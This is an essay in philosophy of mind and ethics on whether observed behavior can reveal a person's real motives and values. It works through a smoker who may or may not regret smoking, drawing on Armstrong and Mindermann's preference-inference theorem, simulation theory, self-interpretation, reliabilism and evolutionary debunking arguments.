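Behavior that a simpler mind could produce is not evidence of a more complicated one. Humans have beliefs about other people's beliefs, and they share an ancestor with chimpanzees. But if beliefs about food, rivals and other things in their surroundings are enough to explain everything chimpanzees do, Sober says we should stay agnostic about whether they also have beliefs about others' beliefs. To decide, researchers have to find behavior that only this further ability would produce.

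Something similar is true of the smoker. She and a reader who regrets his own cravings probably inherited the capacity for such regret from the same ancestors, so it would be strange to think she lacks it. But not everyone with that capacity regrets smoking, and she would buy cigarettes as long as she wanted them, with or without regrets. To tell whether she has any, the reader needs to see behavior that a contented smoker wouldn't show, such as paying a neighbor to lock up the tobacco.

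Sober's argument supports some of what Armstrong and Mindermann said a reader must assume. If the reader knows how his own wants lead to actions, common ancestry is a reason to think the target's wants lead to actions in a similar way. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, his own behavior is as compatible with reversed or missing wants as the target's is, so the argument helps him only if he knows his own wants from something other than his behavior.

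### Reading others with one's own decisions

Common ancestry also affects how people read each other. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether we predict others by applying knowledge about minds or by imagining ourselves in their position and seeing what we would decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* calls the first process information-rich and the second informationally poor. Carruthers and Fodor favor the information-rich account and think people have innate knowledge of psychology.

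In *Simulation, simplicity, and selection* (2009), the philosopher Armin Schulz argues that selection favored reading minds by imagining oneself in the other person's place, at least for part of the task. A reader has to work out which beliefs and desires someone has, and then what a person with those beliefs and desires would decide. His argument concerns only the second step. Deciding what to do given certain beliefs and desires is much the same problem whether they are one's own or someone else's, and everyone already has the machinery to solve it. A separate system for predicting other people's decisions would take up memory and energy, and the brain would have to connect it to its other systems.

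A duplicate system could still be useful if it let people predict others while making their own decisions, or if it served as a backup. Schulz doubts both. A man deciding whether to trust a trading partner needs to know what the partner will do before he can choose, so running the two processes at once would gain him little. Indirect experimental evidence also suggests that they interfere with each other. Schulz doubts that a duplicate would work as a backup because he expects the two systems to occupy much the same parts of the brain, as they seem to for simple emotions, so an injury that destroyed one would usually destroy the other.

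Schulz acknowledges assuming that mind-reading evolved mainly by natural selection, because it improved people's dealings with others. He thinks his argument favors simulation but doesn't settle the dispute.

If he is right, people can predict others well while knowing little about how minds work, because they can use their own minds as a model. Their accuracy depends on how alike the two minds are. Someone who has never smoked might imagine the woman's decision with his own desires, conclude that he would walk past the shop, and wrongly infer that she doesn't care about her health. The interested men in the speed-dating studies may have made a similar error by starting from their own level of interest.

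A reader can predict a mistake by simulation without recognizing it as one. If he gives as little weight to next year as a smoker does, he will correctly predict that she buys the cigarettes, because in her place he would buy them. But his decision process produces the purchase without indicating whether it serves or defeats what he wants. He might also imagine how she feels that evening and predict her regret. The two imagined states then conflict, and he must decide which one to treat as showing what she values, just as he would have to in his own case.

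### The same machinery with different settings

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) offers a genetic argument that human minds are very alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, imagines a complex trait that requires six particular genes, each carried by one person in ten. Only one person in a million (0.1⁶) would have all six, so the genes would almost never help their carriers and selection wouldn't spread them. Complex traits must therefore evolve one gene at a time, with each gene becoming nearly universal before another that depends on it can spread. Members of a species can still differ in simpler ways, as birds do in the smoothness of their feathers, but they share complex traits such as wings.

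The same goes for complex machinery in the brain, so Yudkowsky thinks every culture has joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise. The one exception he allows is that men and women could differ in their emotional makeup where selection pulled the sexes in opposite directions, because neither sex can replace the other.

Commenters on the essay thought this too strong. A gene that depends on a second gene can spread when only a fifth of the population carries the second, as long as it does no harm on its own, although selection for it is then five times weaker. Selection can also maintain several types at once if each does best when rare, as it did with the levels of cleverness in Heller and Mohlin's model. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* describes a book in which Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending accept that people haven't had time to evolve new complex adaptations since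 leaving their ancestral environment, but argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

One commenter used pity as an example. Nearly everyone can feel it, but some people feel a great deal and others almost none, so the fact that it is universal is little help in predicting how much a particular person will feel. Common ancestry is therefore better evidence for which kinds of motive people have than for how strong those motives are. The contented and the reluctant smoker have the same mental machinery and differ only in how much harm they expect and how much weight they give it.

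Culture also affects how people read each other's minds. According to Cognition and Culture's *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, there is no evidence of any culture whose healthy adults can't attribute beliefs, intentions and desires. But Schulz points out in *Explaining Human Mind-Reading* that cultures differ in what they emphasize. He now thinks that evolved expectations about other minds leave too many possibilities to sort through in real time, and that cultures supply tools for narrowing them down. Someone who grew up on pop songs about how people stay the same underneath will look for stable character, while someone who grew up on the Indian epic *Mahabharata* will learn that Arjuna's duties as a son predict his actions better than his personal wishes do. Social roles help too, since anyone who knows who leads the hunt can guess what he is thinking about when the hunters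 gather.

### Why people agree about each other

Armstrong found his own theorem counterintuitive at first, and he has stated a strong form of the objection. He watches other people and forms a view of what they want. They often tell him he is right, and he can use the view to predict what they do next. He seems to have inferred their preferences from their behavior, contrary to the theorem.

His explanation is the empathy machine that people share, which he divides into two parts. An empathy module, $E$, turns someone's behavior into an estimate of what that person wants, and a prediction module, $P$, turns the estimate into a forecast. Let $h_K$ be the history of Kay's behavior. Since evolution doesn't build a new module for every individual, Harry and Jane have similar ones and reach similar conclusions about her:

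$$E_H(h_K)\approx E_J(h_K).$$

Kay also uses her module on herself. She has a richer record, $\check h_K$, which includes her private deliberations, but the result is still much the same:

$$E_H(h_K)\approx E_J(h_K)\approx E_K(\check h_K).$$

So Harry, Jane and Kay all agree. The forecasts are good because $E$ and $P$ evolved together. Armstrong concludes that he and his critics are both right, because inferring wants from behavior requires assumptions, and people with these particular assumptions can do it.

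Armstrong thinks listening to one's gut is a good way for one human to understand another. He worries more about cases outside the range where the modules work. People from distant times and cultures are harder to read than we tend to imagine. He considers the aliens of *Star Trek* more typical than the people of seventh-century China, because the aliens are slightly exaggerated modern humans. People who had heavily modified their own minds would be even harder to read.

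He also gives the example of a programmer building a clickbait detector, who collects articles that people will click on but won't really want to read. She has to use her own empathy module to choose them, so her judgments about what readers want go into the program, even if she thinks she is only debugging it.

Some of Armstrong's readers objected. One compared values to the filenames on a computer. A physicist could simulate every particle in the machine without mentioning files, and changing a few words in Armstrong's argument would "prove" that computers don't have any. Yet files are a useful way to describe what a computer does, and defining them as what appears in the file viewer is imperfect but meaningful. Perhaps values are likewise whatever people's actions tend to promote. Armstrong liked the comparison but didn't want to rely on it too heavily. It also supports his point, since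 someone has to choose the file viewer, which for a smoker means deciding whether the cigarettes or the resolution to quit should count as the value.

Another reader thought that people overestimate how well they read each other and often settle for crude judgments such as "he just wants money". Armstrong accepted this, but replied that everyone agrees that a man who is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches is angry and means harm. He added that people agree far more often than random agents would. Both claims are true, but the module would produce this agreement whether or not the judgments were right.

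### How much agreement is worth

Suppose reluctant and contented smokers are equally common, and a reader correctly calls 80 percent of the reluctant ones reluctant but mistakenly calls 30 percent of the contented ones reluctant too. If he calls a woman reluctant, the odds that he is right are 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. If five such readers judge her independently and all call her reluctant, the odds are that ratio to the fifth power, or about 135 to 1. But if they all run the same module on the same behavior, they will always agree, and their five verdicts provide no more evidence than one.

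The table also covers intermediate possibilities, where something about the woman's behavior triggers the same response in all five some of the time and they judge independently the rest of the time.

| How often the five respond as one | Odds of reluctance when all five say so | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 135 to 1 | 99% |
| One case in ten | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Half the time | 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
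| Always | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |

Even if readers all respond the same way in only a tenth of cases, the odds fall by more than nine tenths. Agreement still protects against the quirks of a single reader, who may be tired or have a grudge. It is also stronger evidence when the readers come from cultures with different habits of explanation, as the Americans and Indians in the 1984 comparison did, because their agreement probably doesn't come from a story they all heard as children, though it could still come from a bias they all inherited.

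The figures of 80 and 30 percent describe the module's accuracy, which nobody has established. If it also called 80 percent of contented smokers reluctant, agreement among five hundred readers would provide no evidence. So we need to check the module against something other than readers' agreement.

### The target's own report

Carruthers denies that even Kay can simply look and see what she wants. In *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) and a later, longer book, he argues that people learn about their own attitudes by turning their ability to read minds on themselves. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (Carruthers, 2011) summarizes the case. On his account, Kay has evidence about herself that nobody else has, including her mental images and what she says to herself on the way to the shop, but she has to interpret it, as she has to interpret what other people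 do and say.

Much of his evidence comes from experiments on cognitive dissonance. Researchers get students to write an essay against their own opinion, for example in favor of higher tuition fees. They lead some students to think they had little choice and others to think they chose freely, perhaps by having them sign a statement saying so. Afterward, the students who believe they chose freely report weaker opposition to the fees, and sometimes even support. The others report the same views as before. The essays are usually equally good in both groups, so better arguments don't explain the difference.

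Carruthers thinks the students use mind-reading on themselves, judge that they have freely done something bad, and so feel bad. When given a questionnaire, they try out possible answers and choose one that makes the feeling go away. They will use any means the researchers offer. If the first question is how much the issue matters, they say it matters little, although they had rated it as important weeks earlier. They then report opposing the fees as strongly as ever and accept full responsibility for the essay. Carruthers thinks that if they could see their real opinion directly, they would notice they were lying and feel worse.

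Kay may be in a similar position after a cigarette she regrets. If a reader first asks how important her health is, she may say not very, and look like a contented smoker. If he first asks whether she could have resisted the cigarette, she may say no, and look like a reluctant one. She could be equally sincere both times. This is a worry even if nobody has tested it on smokers, because a reader who counts her answer as confirmation rarely knows what she would have said if he had asked the questions in another order.

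In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Most of the time people didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, some citing features that only that face had. But a preference between two strangers' photographs is slight, and a smoker who wants to quit would probably notice if someone told her she had never wanted to.

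Some philosophers object to Carruthers that people only sometimes interpret themselves and at other times know their thoughts directly. He replies that they haven't explained when each happens, and that the students in the dissonance experiments were thinking ordinary thoughts under conditions in which direct knowledge should have worked if it ever does. A philosopher who responded to his summary questioned whether people could interpret themselves without any direct access to their beliefs. If Kay hears herself say inwardly, "I should quit", she needs to know that she usually believes what she says inwardly before she can conclude that she believes it, and it is hard to see how she could have confirmed that without such access. The same philosopher noted that the experiments show self-knowledge to be fallible, but not that it is as fallible as our knowledge of others.

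Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009) also disagree with Carruthers, arguing in *Metacognition is prior* that the ability to monitor one's own mind came before the ability to read others'. Both sides agree that evidence of self-monitoring in species that can't read minds would strongly support this view.

A target's agreement with a judgment of her motives therefore gives that judgment some support, because she has more evidence than others do and, as Carruthers says, people's reports about their attitudes are generally reliable. But if she interprets that evidence with the same module as everyone else, she will repeat any error the module makes in everyone. Her report is also least trustworthy about conduct that makes her feel bad. Carruthers suspects that people find it hard to accept that they interpret their own minds because the module contains a shortcut that leads anyone who thinks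 she is in a certain state of mind to conclude that she is.

### Measuring the brain

A brain scanner doesn't rely on empathy, so it might seem to provide an independent check on our judgments of other people's motives. Armstrong considers a similar idea in *Learning human preferences*, where he distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. With black-box knowledge, we know what the agent does in every situation. With white-box knowledge, we know how its internal mechanism works. With structured white-box knowledge, we also know what each part means, for instance that one part holds its beliefs and another its preferences.

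Many sets of labels can fit the same mechanism, just as many mechanisms can produce the same behavior. Armstrong draws a diagram in which knowledge feeds into beliefs and preferences, and these feed into a part that selects actions. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" would leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. Someone could also apply those two labels to channels that only pass information along, and call the rest of the agent the action selector. This labeling is close to the indifferent planner, and Armstrong thinks favoring simplicity won't rule it out here either.

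A richer idea of what a preference is does rule out such labelings. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and people whose preferences change suddenly have often been through a crisis. Each assumption of this kind leaves fewer possible labelings. Armstrong doesn't know whether a few of them will be enough for a program to find a person's preferences, or whether wants, beliefs and biases are too tangled to separate even with many examples. One reader asked whether preferences might be something onlookers calculate from all the parts of the mechanism together, rather than one of the parts. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the agent, but thought some interpretations might be more natural than others.

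The richer idea comes from our own theory of mind, and so do the first data. To find out which pattern of brain activity corresponds to craving, researchers have to scan people when they seem to be craving, and they can identify those moments only from what people say and do. A scanner trained this way could still be useful. It might show that Kay's brain responds to cigarettes the same way it did before she began to say she enjoyed them less. But if people systematically mistake habit for craving, the scanner will mislabel habit as craving too.

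### Later endorsement

A reader can also wait for later evidence. Suppose a friend thinks Kay is a reluctant smoker and hides her cigarettes, and a year after quitting she thanks him. By then she has no craving to distort her judgment, and she knows from experience what life is like with and without smoking. Her thanks are better evidence of her values than they would have been on the first evening.

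Her thanks depend partly on what her friend did, however. Dissonance theory predicts that someone who has gone through the misery of quitting smoking, and believes she chose to, will find reasons to be glad. She might thank him even if she had been a contented smoker. If nine in ten reluctant smokers and six in ten contented ones would thank him, her thanks favor her having been reluctant by only 3 to 2. He would learn more by comparing her with smokers whom nobody helped. If those who went on smoking are just as glad that they did, people are endorsing whatever happened to them, and their thanks can't show what they wanted beforehand.

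### Calibrating the reader

In a 1998 essay about philosophers who rely on their intuitions, Robert Cummins argued that nobody should trust an instrument without calibrating it. People could check Galileo's telescope by pointing it at distant things on Earth and then going to look at them, and they had to do this before they could treat the mountains it showed on the moon as evidence. He thought intuitions are in a worse position because calibrating them takes some other way of finding out the facts, and once we have that we no longer need the intuitions.

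Some attributions of motive can be checked in another way. Kimbrough and colleagues could check them because they set their students' payoffs, and someone who misjudges why another person is reaching for the salt soon sees the mistake. People have calibrated their judgment on thousands of such cases, so it deserves trust in similar ones.

The telescope's success on Earth carried over to the moon because light and lenses behave the same way in both cases. There is less reason to think that a reader who can tell when someone wants the salt can also tell whether a smoker regrets smoking. Someone who reaches for the salt rarely has mixed feelings about it, so the reader can assume that she wants it. That assumption fails if the smoker is reluctant. The reader's record in easy cases shows that he is good at seeing what people are trying to get, but he has had no feedback on his judgments about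 what they would rather be trying to get.

Cummins's standard may be too strict, though. People could at first check thermometers only roughly, against what felt hot or cold to the touch. They came to trust thermometers over touch because readings from instruments of different designs agreed more closely than people's sensations did. Checks on a motive could improve in the same way if they go wrong for different reasons. Kay might interpret herself with the same module she uses on her neighbors, but that module doesn't decide what she does with her money. Suppose she pays in the evening to have her tobacco locked up, says she wants to quit whichever question comes first, and is more grateful a year later than smokers whom nobody helped. Craving, the order of the questions and the wish to justify the past might each explain some of this, but none of them alone explains all three. Agreement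 among five neighbors who have all watched her from across the street adds much less evidence.

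## Does accuracy about motives justify the values attributed?

Suppose that for a year Kay's neighbor has correctly predicted every pack she buys, on the assumption that she wants to smoke and doesn't mind wanting to. He may conclude that she really is a contented smoker, that he is entitled to believe this, and that nobody should come between her and her cigarettes. He has then made three inferences:

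- from "my attribution predicted well" to "it is true"
- from "it is true" to "I am justified in believing it"
- from "she wants to smoke" to "smoking is good for her" or "people ought to let her smoke"

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, Kay may be a reluctant smoker whose purchases are easy to predict. Her neighbor may be right about her by luck. Or he may have excellent reasons to think she wants to smoke, though smoking is bad for her.

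### From good prediction to truth

Wilkins and Griffiths defend the inference from success to truth for everyday beliefs in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*. They call any argument that connects true belief with practical success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle that Constantine supposedly won in 312 because his Christian beliefs were true. Their own argument connects the truth of everyday beliefs with reproductive success.

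Wilkins and Griffiths think that tracking truth is how a mind increases fitness, so it is a mistake to ask whether selection favors truth or fitness. They compare this to frogs that signal by waving a leg. Biologists can sensibly ask whether selection favored leg-waving because it works beside noisy streams or because silent signals don't attract predators. But both are ways of increasing fitness, so it makes no sense to treat increased fitness as a rival to either explanation. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass and uses about 20 percent of its oxygen, so it must do something valuable, and they find it hard to see what its basic function could be except tracking truth. They explain mistakes by the energy that accuracy takes and by the need to act on poor evidence, when avoiding one kind of error means making more of another. On their view, even a tendency to raise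 false alarms is compatible with selection for tracking truth, because an animal tracks truth as well as possible if it gets "as much relevant truth as [it] can afford".

According to Wilkins and Griffiths, a belief is useful because it fits the world, which makes actions based on it succeed. If the neighbor only needs to know when Kay will be out, his belief has to fit her movements. Whether she wishes she were free of the craving is relevant to him only if it could change something she does that affects him. The bridge therefore supports the attribution "she is going out to get cigarettes". It also supports some attributions of regret, because regret can change what people buy, promise and ask for. But it does not support one attribution over another that predicts the same behavior.

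### From truth to justification

If the neighbor decided that Kay is a reluctant smoker by tossing a coin, or because he dislikes smoke and hopes she will quit, he wouldn't be justified even if he were right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed an explanation in 1979, now called process reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning usually do, while wishful thinking and guesswork often don't. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, but it has to be well above half.

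A belief based on inference also needs justified premises. Suppose the neighbor reasons that Kay buys cigarettes, that people don't mind wanting what they buy, and that she is therefore contented. His conclusion is only as well justified as his assumption about what people mind.

If Goldman is right, the evolutionary argument for accuracy could show that many of our attributions are justified. People wouldn't need to know the argument, just as they don't need to know optics to be justified in trusting their eyes. Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that anyone could. One day, through this power, he comes to believe that the President is in New York. His belief comes from a reliable process, yet it doesn't seem justified.

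Someone with accurate hunches about other people's motives might seem to be in Norman's position. But Jack Lyons holds that a belief formed without inference is justified only if it comes from a system that develops through learning and innate constraints together, and whose workings we can't introspect. He thinks we picture Norman acquiring his power suddenly, perhaps through a surgeon's prank. Our ability to see that someone is reaching for the salt, by contrast, probably meets Lyons's condition. Most people also have evidence that Norman lacks, because they have acted on such judgments thousands of times and seen how things turned out.

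Another objection concerns people deceived by an evil demon, whose false perceptions seem exactly like ours. Their perception is unreliable, yet they have the same evidence as we do and seem just as justified. Ada was in a milder version of this position when Ben ate fish for nine days to hide his taste for roots. She falsely believed he preferred fish, but she had watched him carefully and concluded what anyone would have. Some reliabilists reply that we should judge a process by how it performs in our own world, not in the demon's. Similarly, watching what people choose may be a good way to learn what they like even though it failed with Ben.

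### Which process has to be reliable?

The neighbor's judgment about Kay happens only once, and something that happens once has no success rate. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, point out that only types of process can be reliable, and that every particular process belongs to countless types. They imagine Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree, and believes that it is one. The process that produces her belief is an instance of seeing, of recognizing a leaf's shape, and of classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. Sight is fairly reliable, recognizing maple leaves is more so, and classifying trees behind solid obstructions is generally very unreliable. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

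The same problem affects attributions of motive. Suppose the neighbor makes 1,000 of them. In 950 he judges what someone is trying to get, and he is right 98 percent of the time. In the other 50 he judges whether someone approves of her own desire, and he is right 60 percent of the time. Overall he is right in 931 + 30 = 961 cases, or about 96 percent. His belief that Kay is contented is both an attribution of motive, a type he gets right 96 percent of the time, and a judgment about whether someone approves of her own desire, a type he gets right only 60 percent of the time.

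Conee and Feldman consider several ways of choosing the right type. Everyday categories such as "hasty glance" are too broad, since a glance is enough to see a tree in the yard but not to count its leaves. Mental habits don't work either, because one belief can draw on several at once or on none. Natural kinds, the categories that science uses, also fail to pick out a single type, since one act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and perhaps a case of recognizing a face. They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

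We can decide how far to trust the neighbor without solving this problem. We can use the narrowest type for which we know his success rate, which makes the 60 percent more informative about Kay than the 96 percent. Conee and Feldman could fairly object that this is a practical rule and not a theory of justification. But it is enough to show why the general success of human mind-reading, which comes mostly from easy cases, is poor support for a judgment about Kay's values.

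### Hunger, resentment and lifelong aims

The evolutionary support for an attribution also depends on its type. It is strongest for states such as hunger. Everyone inherited the capacity for hunger from the same ancestors, and parents who failed to notice it in their children risked losing them. Someone who offers food also finds out within minutes whether he was right. People sometimes have reason to exaggerate their hunger, but a meal usually reveals this. If the neighbor sees a child staring at his bread and thinks she is hungry, he has good grounds for that belief even if he can't explain them.

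Resentment is a harder case. People everywhere can be angry with someone who has wronged them, so there is good evolutionary support for our idea of what resentment is and what provokes it. There is much less support for the judgment that a particular colleague resents a particular remark. She may have reason to hide her resentment, and if missing an enemy was worse for our ancestors than wrongly suspecting a friend, people may see resentment too readily. Someone who suspects her may also avoid her and never learn that he was wrong.

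Evolutionary support is weakest for judgments about lifelong aims. Suppose a man concludes that his sister's deepest wish is to become a judge. Natural selection could not have prepared him to recognize this specific wish, since courts are too recent. He might need thirty years to learn whether she is glad she pursued it, and by then the pursuit will have changed her. She may not be sure whether she wants to be a judge or wants their father to admire her. He may still be justified, because he has talked with her for years and seen what she gave up to study law. But his justification would come from what he knows about her, and evolution would contribute only the general ability to see people as having aims.

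### Learning where a belief came from

Suppose the man who suspects his colleague then reads that natural selection made people too quick to see hostility. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, explains when such a discovery should change someone's mind. He calls a process "off track" if it doesn't track the truth, as when a doting mother would admire whatever her son did. Some philosophers think a belief from an off-track process can be justified as long as the believer doesn't know where it came from. But Kahane says that, on any plausible view, a believer who finds out can't justifiably keep the belief unless she has other support for it.

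Not every irrelevant cause of a belief gives us reason to doubt it. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. An irrelevant cause undermines a belief only if it leaves no room for the influence of anything that tracks the truth. Even if one medical hypothesis is right that a skin disease first made Karl Marx think about alienation, he might later have found good reasons for his views and kept them for those reasons. Likewise, a man may first notice his colleague's coldness because he is suspicious by nature, then learn from her emails that she does resent him.

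He also needs more than a possible debunking story, since anyone can invent one for any belief. Kahane suggests it might be enough for the off-track explanation to be significantly more plausible than a truth-tracking one. Even a well-supported story may only weaken a belief. Suppose the man first thinks there is an even chance that his colleague resents him. He believes he would feel suspicious in 90 percent of cases where a colleague resented him and 10 percent of cases where she didn't, so once he feels suspicious, he should be 90 percent confident that she resents him. If he then learns that the feeling arises in 60 percent of cases without resentment, his confidence should fall to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. If it arises in 90 percent of them, his confidence should return to 50 percent.

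Debunking removes support from a belief without showing that it is false, so he never gets a reason to believe that she *doesn't* resent him. It can also undermine both sides of a dispute. The shopkeeper may believe Kay is contented only because he likes selling cigarettes, and her family may believe she is reluctant only because they want her to quit. Exposing both motives would leave us not knowing whether she is contented or reluctant.

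### From "she wants it" to "it is good"

Suppose the neighbor correctly and justifiably believes that Kay wants to smoke. It doesn't follow that smoking is good for her, since someone can want to eat berries without knowing they are poisonous. The philosopher Peter Railton connects desire to value by proposing, roughly, that what is good for a person is what she would desire to desire if she were fully informed. A contented smoker who knew everything about cigarettes might still want to want them, while a reluctant one would not. But anyone who uses Railton's account is adding a claim about value that they didn't learn by identifying Kay's motives.

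Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution poses a problem for realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes toward them, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. She begins with judgments that people make nearly everywhere, such as that survival is worth pursuing, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favors. Creatures with the opposite values would have run off cliffs and attacked their offspring, leaving few descendants. Street thinks that selection acted on more basic tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's feeling that a threat to her infant calls for a response, and that these tendencies then shaped our considered judgments. She presents this evolutionary account as speculation and asks what would follow if it were roughly right.

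Realists have to say how selection is related to the truths about value that they believe in. If they say there is no relation, then selection shaped our values independently of those truths, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if most of our values were right. Careful reflection wouldn't correct them, because we can only test some of our value judgments against others, and all of them are suspect for the same reason.

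If realists say there is a relation, Street thinks they must claim that recognizing truths about value helped our ancestors survive. She calls this the tracking account. On the rival account she prefers, value judgments helped our ancestors by linking situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand from a hot surface. This account needs no independent truths about value, and it is clear how it works. An animal that fails to notice a fire gets burned, but a truth about value cannot physically harm those who fail to notice it. The rival account also explains values that many of us reject on reflection, such as the feeling that outsiders matter less, which a realist can hardly explain by saying that it is true.

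Wilkins and Griffiths agree that there is no link between evolutionary success and objective moral truth. They cite Darwin's remark that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". In *When do evolutionary explanations of belief debunk belief?*, Griffiths and Wilkins (2010) ask whether evolution undermines beliefs in science and religion as well as morality, and find that a reply to this challenge may work in one domain but not another. In morality, the challenge threatens only the view that moral judgments have to match independent moral facts.

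### Replies to Street

Some realists defend tracking directly. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to it are flawed, so selection could have favored grasping moral facts. A realist who took this view would still have to explain, for each value, how grasping it helped our ancestors in a way that merely acting as if it were true would not have. A similar problem arose earlier with behaviorally equivalent attributions.

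Others look for a third factor that connects selection with value, so that our judgments can match the truth without having been caused by it. David Enoch proposed in 2010 that the factor is survival. If survival is at least somewhat good, things that help us survive tend to be good too, and selection pushed us toward valuing those things. Our value judgments would then tend to be true, and Enoch doesn't need to claim that anyone ever detected a truth about value. But he assumes that survival is good, which is one of the judgments that Street says we have no independent reason to trust. Enoch can answer that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on some observations, so a demand for wholly independent support would undermine much more than ethics. Still, a third factor of this kind does little to answer my neighbor's question about Kay, since knowing that survival is somewhat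 good doesn't show how much pleasure is worth giving up for it.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers what follows if a particular claim about value is true and what follows if it is false. He argues that the realist has a tenable reply in either case, so Street's dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had about how they know what is valuable.

Kahane is more worried about how far debunking spreads. Some philosophers use it selectively. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, for example, explain our horror at pushing someone in front of a trolley to save five others as an evolved response to hands-on violence, and take this to favor utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Kahane answers that selection also explains why we care about other people at all. If that concern is baseless, extending it to everyone won't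 improve it, just as counting all the grass in the world is pointless if counting the blades in your own yard is. Utilitarians also need to know what well-being is, and the belief that pain is bad is among the easiest to explain by selection. In a later paper, *Evolution and impartiality* (2014), Kahane argues against Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek that if evolution undermines partiality toward ourselves and our families, it also undermines the conviction that suffering is bad.

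Kahane concludes that if debunking works at all, it probably undermines very many of our values, including some of the most basic. He doesn't think anyone has yet shown that it undermines all of them, because values vary so much across cultures and periods that selection can't straightforwardly explain every one.

Selection explains Kay's wish for a long life at least as well as it explains her craving, so the craving's evolutionary origin is no reason to dismiss it while treating the wish as what she really values. Derek Parfit made a similar point about people who would rather have great agony later than a milder pain soon. He thought their preference irrational, but he also thought that its evolutionary explanation neither supported nor undermined the claim that it was justified. Kahane thinks Parfit conceded too little to debunkers, since an evolutionary explanation can undermine a belief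 that rests on intuition alone. On either view, Kay's neighbor can't settle which of her desires deserves more weight by finding out which of them evolved.

### What survives if realism fails

Even if Street is right that nothing is good independently of people's attitudes, "Kay wants to quit" can still be true, because it is a claim about Kay's psychology. Street's argument depends on claims of this kind, since her evidence for the influence of selection is that nearly all of us value our survival and our children.

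Street thinks value depends on the attitudes of the people who value things. As an example, she describes a view on which people have a reason to do something if they would judge that they do in reflective equilibrium, the state they would reach by testing their value judgments against one another and the facts until everything fits together. On this view, Kay can be wrong about what she has reason to do, for instance if she judges smoking worthwhile but would not in reflective equilibrium.

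Getting her attitudes right then matters more than it would if realism were true. A realist who thought health was good for everyone, whatever their attitudes, could misread Kay completely and still be right that quitting would be good for her. To judge that, someone who accepts a view like Street's would have to know what Kay cares about, how strongly, and which of her attitudes she would give up if they conflicted. These are the hardest parts of her mind to infer from behavior. If two accounts of her attitudes fit everything she does, we will be unsure what is good for her as well as what she wants. And if Armstrong is right that attributing preferences is only an interpretation, then on a view like Street's the claim that quitting would be good for her is partly an interpretation too.

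Street suggests, for example, that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature that feels it is moved to avoid or stop it. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they still have the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. A nurse who recognized the sensation and assumed that it still bothered the patient would be wrong about his attitude, and so wrong that the sensation gave him a reason to seek relief.

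### Bias or preference

Psychologists call it a bias when the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for chocolate. Nobody calls it a bias when people pay more for better chocolate. But in both cases a feature of the situation changes the price someone will accept, and we could write both into one formula. Suppose a woman will pay

$$w = 2 + q + 0.05\,d$$

dollars for a box, where $q$ is its quality from 0 to 10 and $d$ is the last two digits of her number. If the quality is 6 and her digits are 80, she will pay up to 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 dollars. The shop charges 11, so she buys it.

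| What we count as her wants | What we count as her mistakes | Value of the box to her | Result of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and digits | Nothing | 12 | Gains 1 |
| Quality | Digits | 8 | Loses 3 |
| Neither | Quality and digits | 2 | Loses 9 |

All three rows predict the same purchase at every price. Most people choose the second because they think quality is a reason to pay more for chocolate and a social security number isn't. That is a judgment about what is worth paying for, but it seems so obvious that people can easily mistake it for an observation about the woman.

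Asking her would not let us avoid this judgment. If we told her about the digits, she would probably say they shouldn't count, but relying on that answer assumes that what she says on reflection has more authority than what she does at the till. We would have to apply that rule elsewhere. Suppose she can't tell fine chocolate from the ordinary kind in a blind tasting but still enjoys knowing that it is fine. Some people would call this snobbery a mistake, others would call it a pleasure worth paying for, and her own view might depend on which of them she spoke to last.

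We can't use evolution to distinguish tastes from biases either. There are evolutionary explanations for both liking sugar and suspecting strangers, yet we call the first a taste and the second a bias. We distinguish them because we think sweetness is a reason to eat something, while the fact that someone is a stranger is poor evidence that he is dangerous.

The judgment is much less obvious in Kay's case, where the low weight she gives to the future takes the place of the digits. Parfit would call it irrational to care so much less about later pain. Someone else could agree with him on every fact about Kay's behavior and still say that how much a person cares about her future is up to her.

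### A perfect forecast

Suppose the neighbor can predict what Kay would do in any situation. He knows that she will thank him in a year if he hides her cigarettes, and that at sixty she will regret nothing if he doesn't. Each of these future Kays approves of what happened to her, so he can't use both as his guide.

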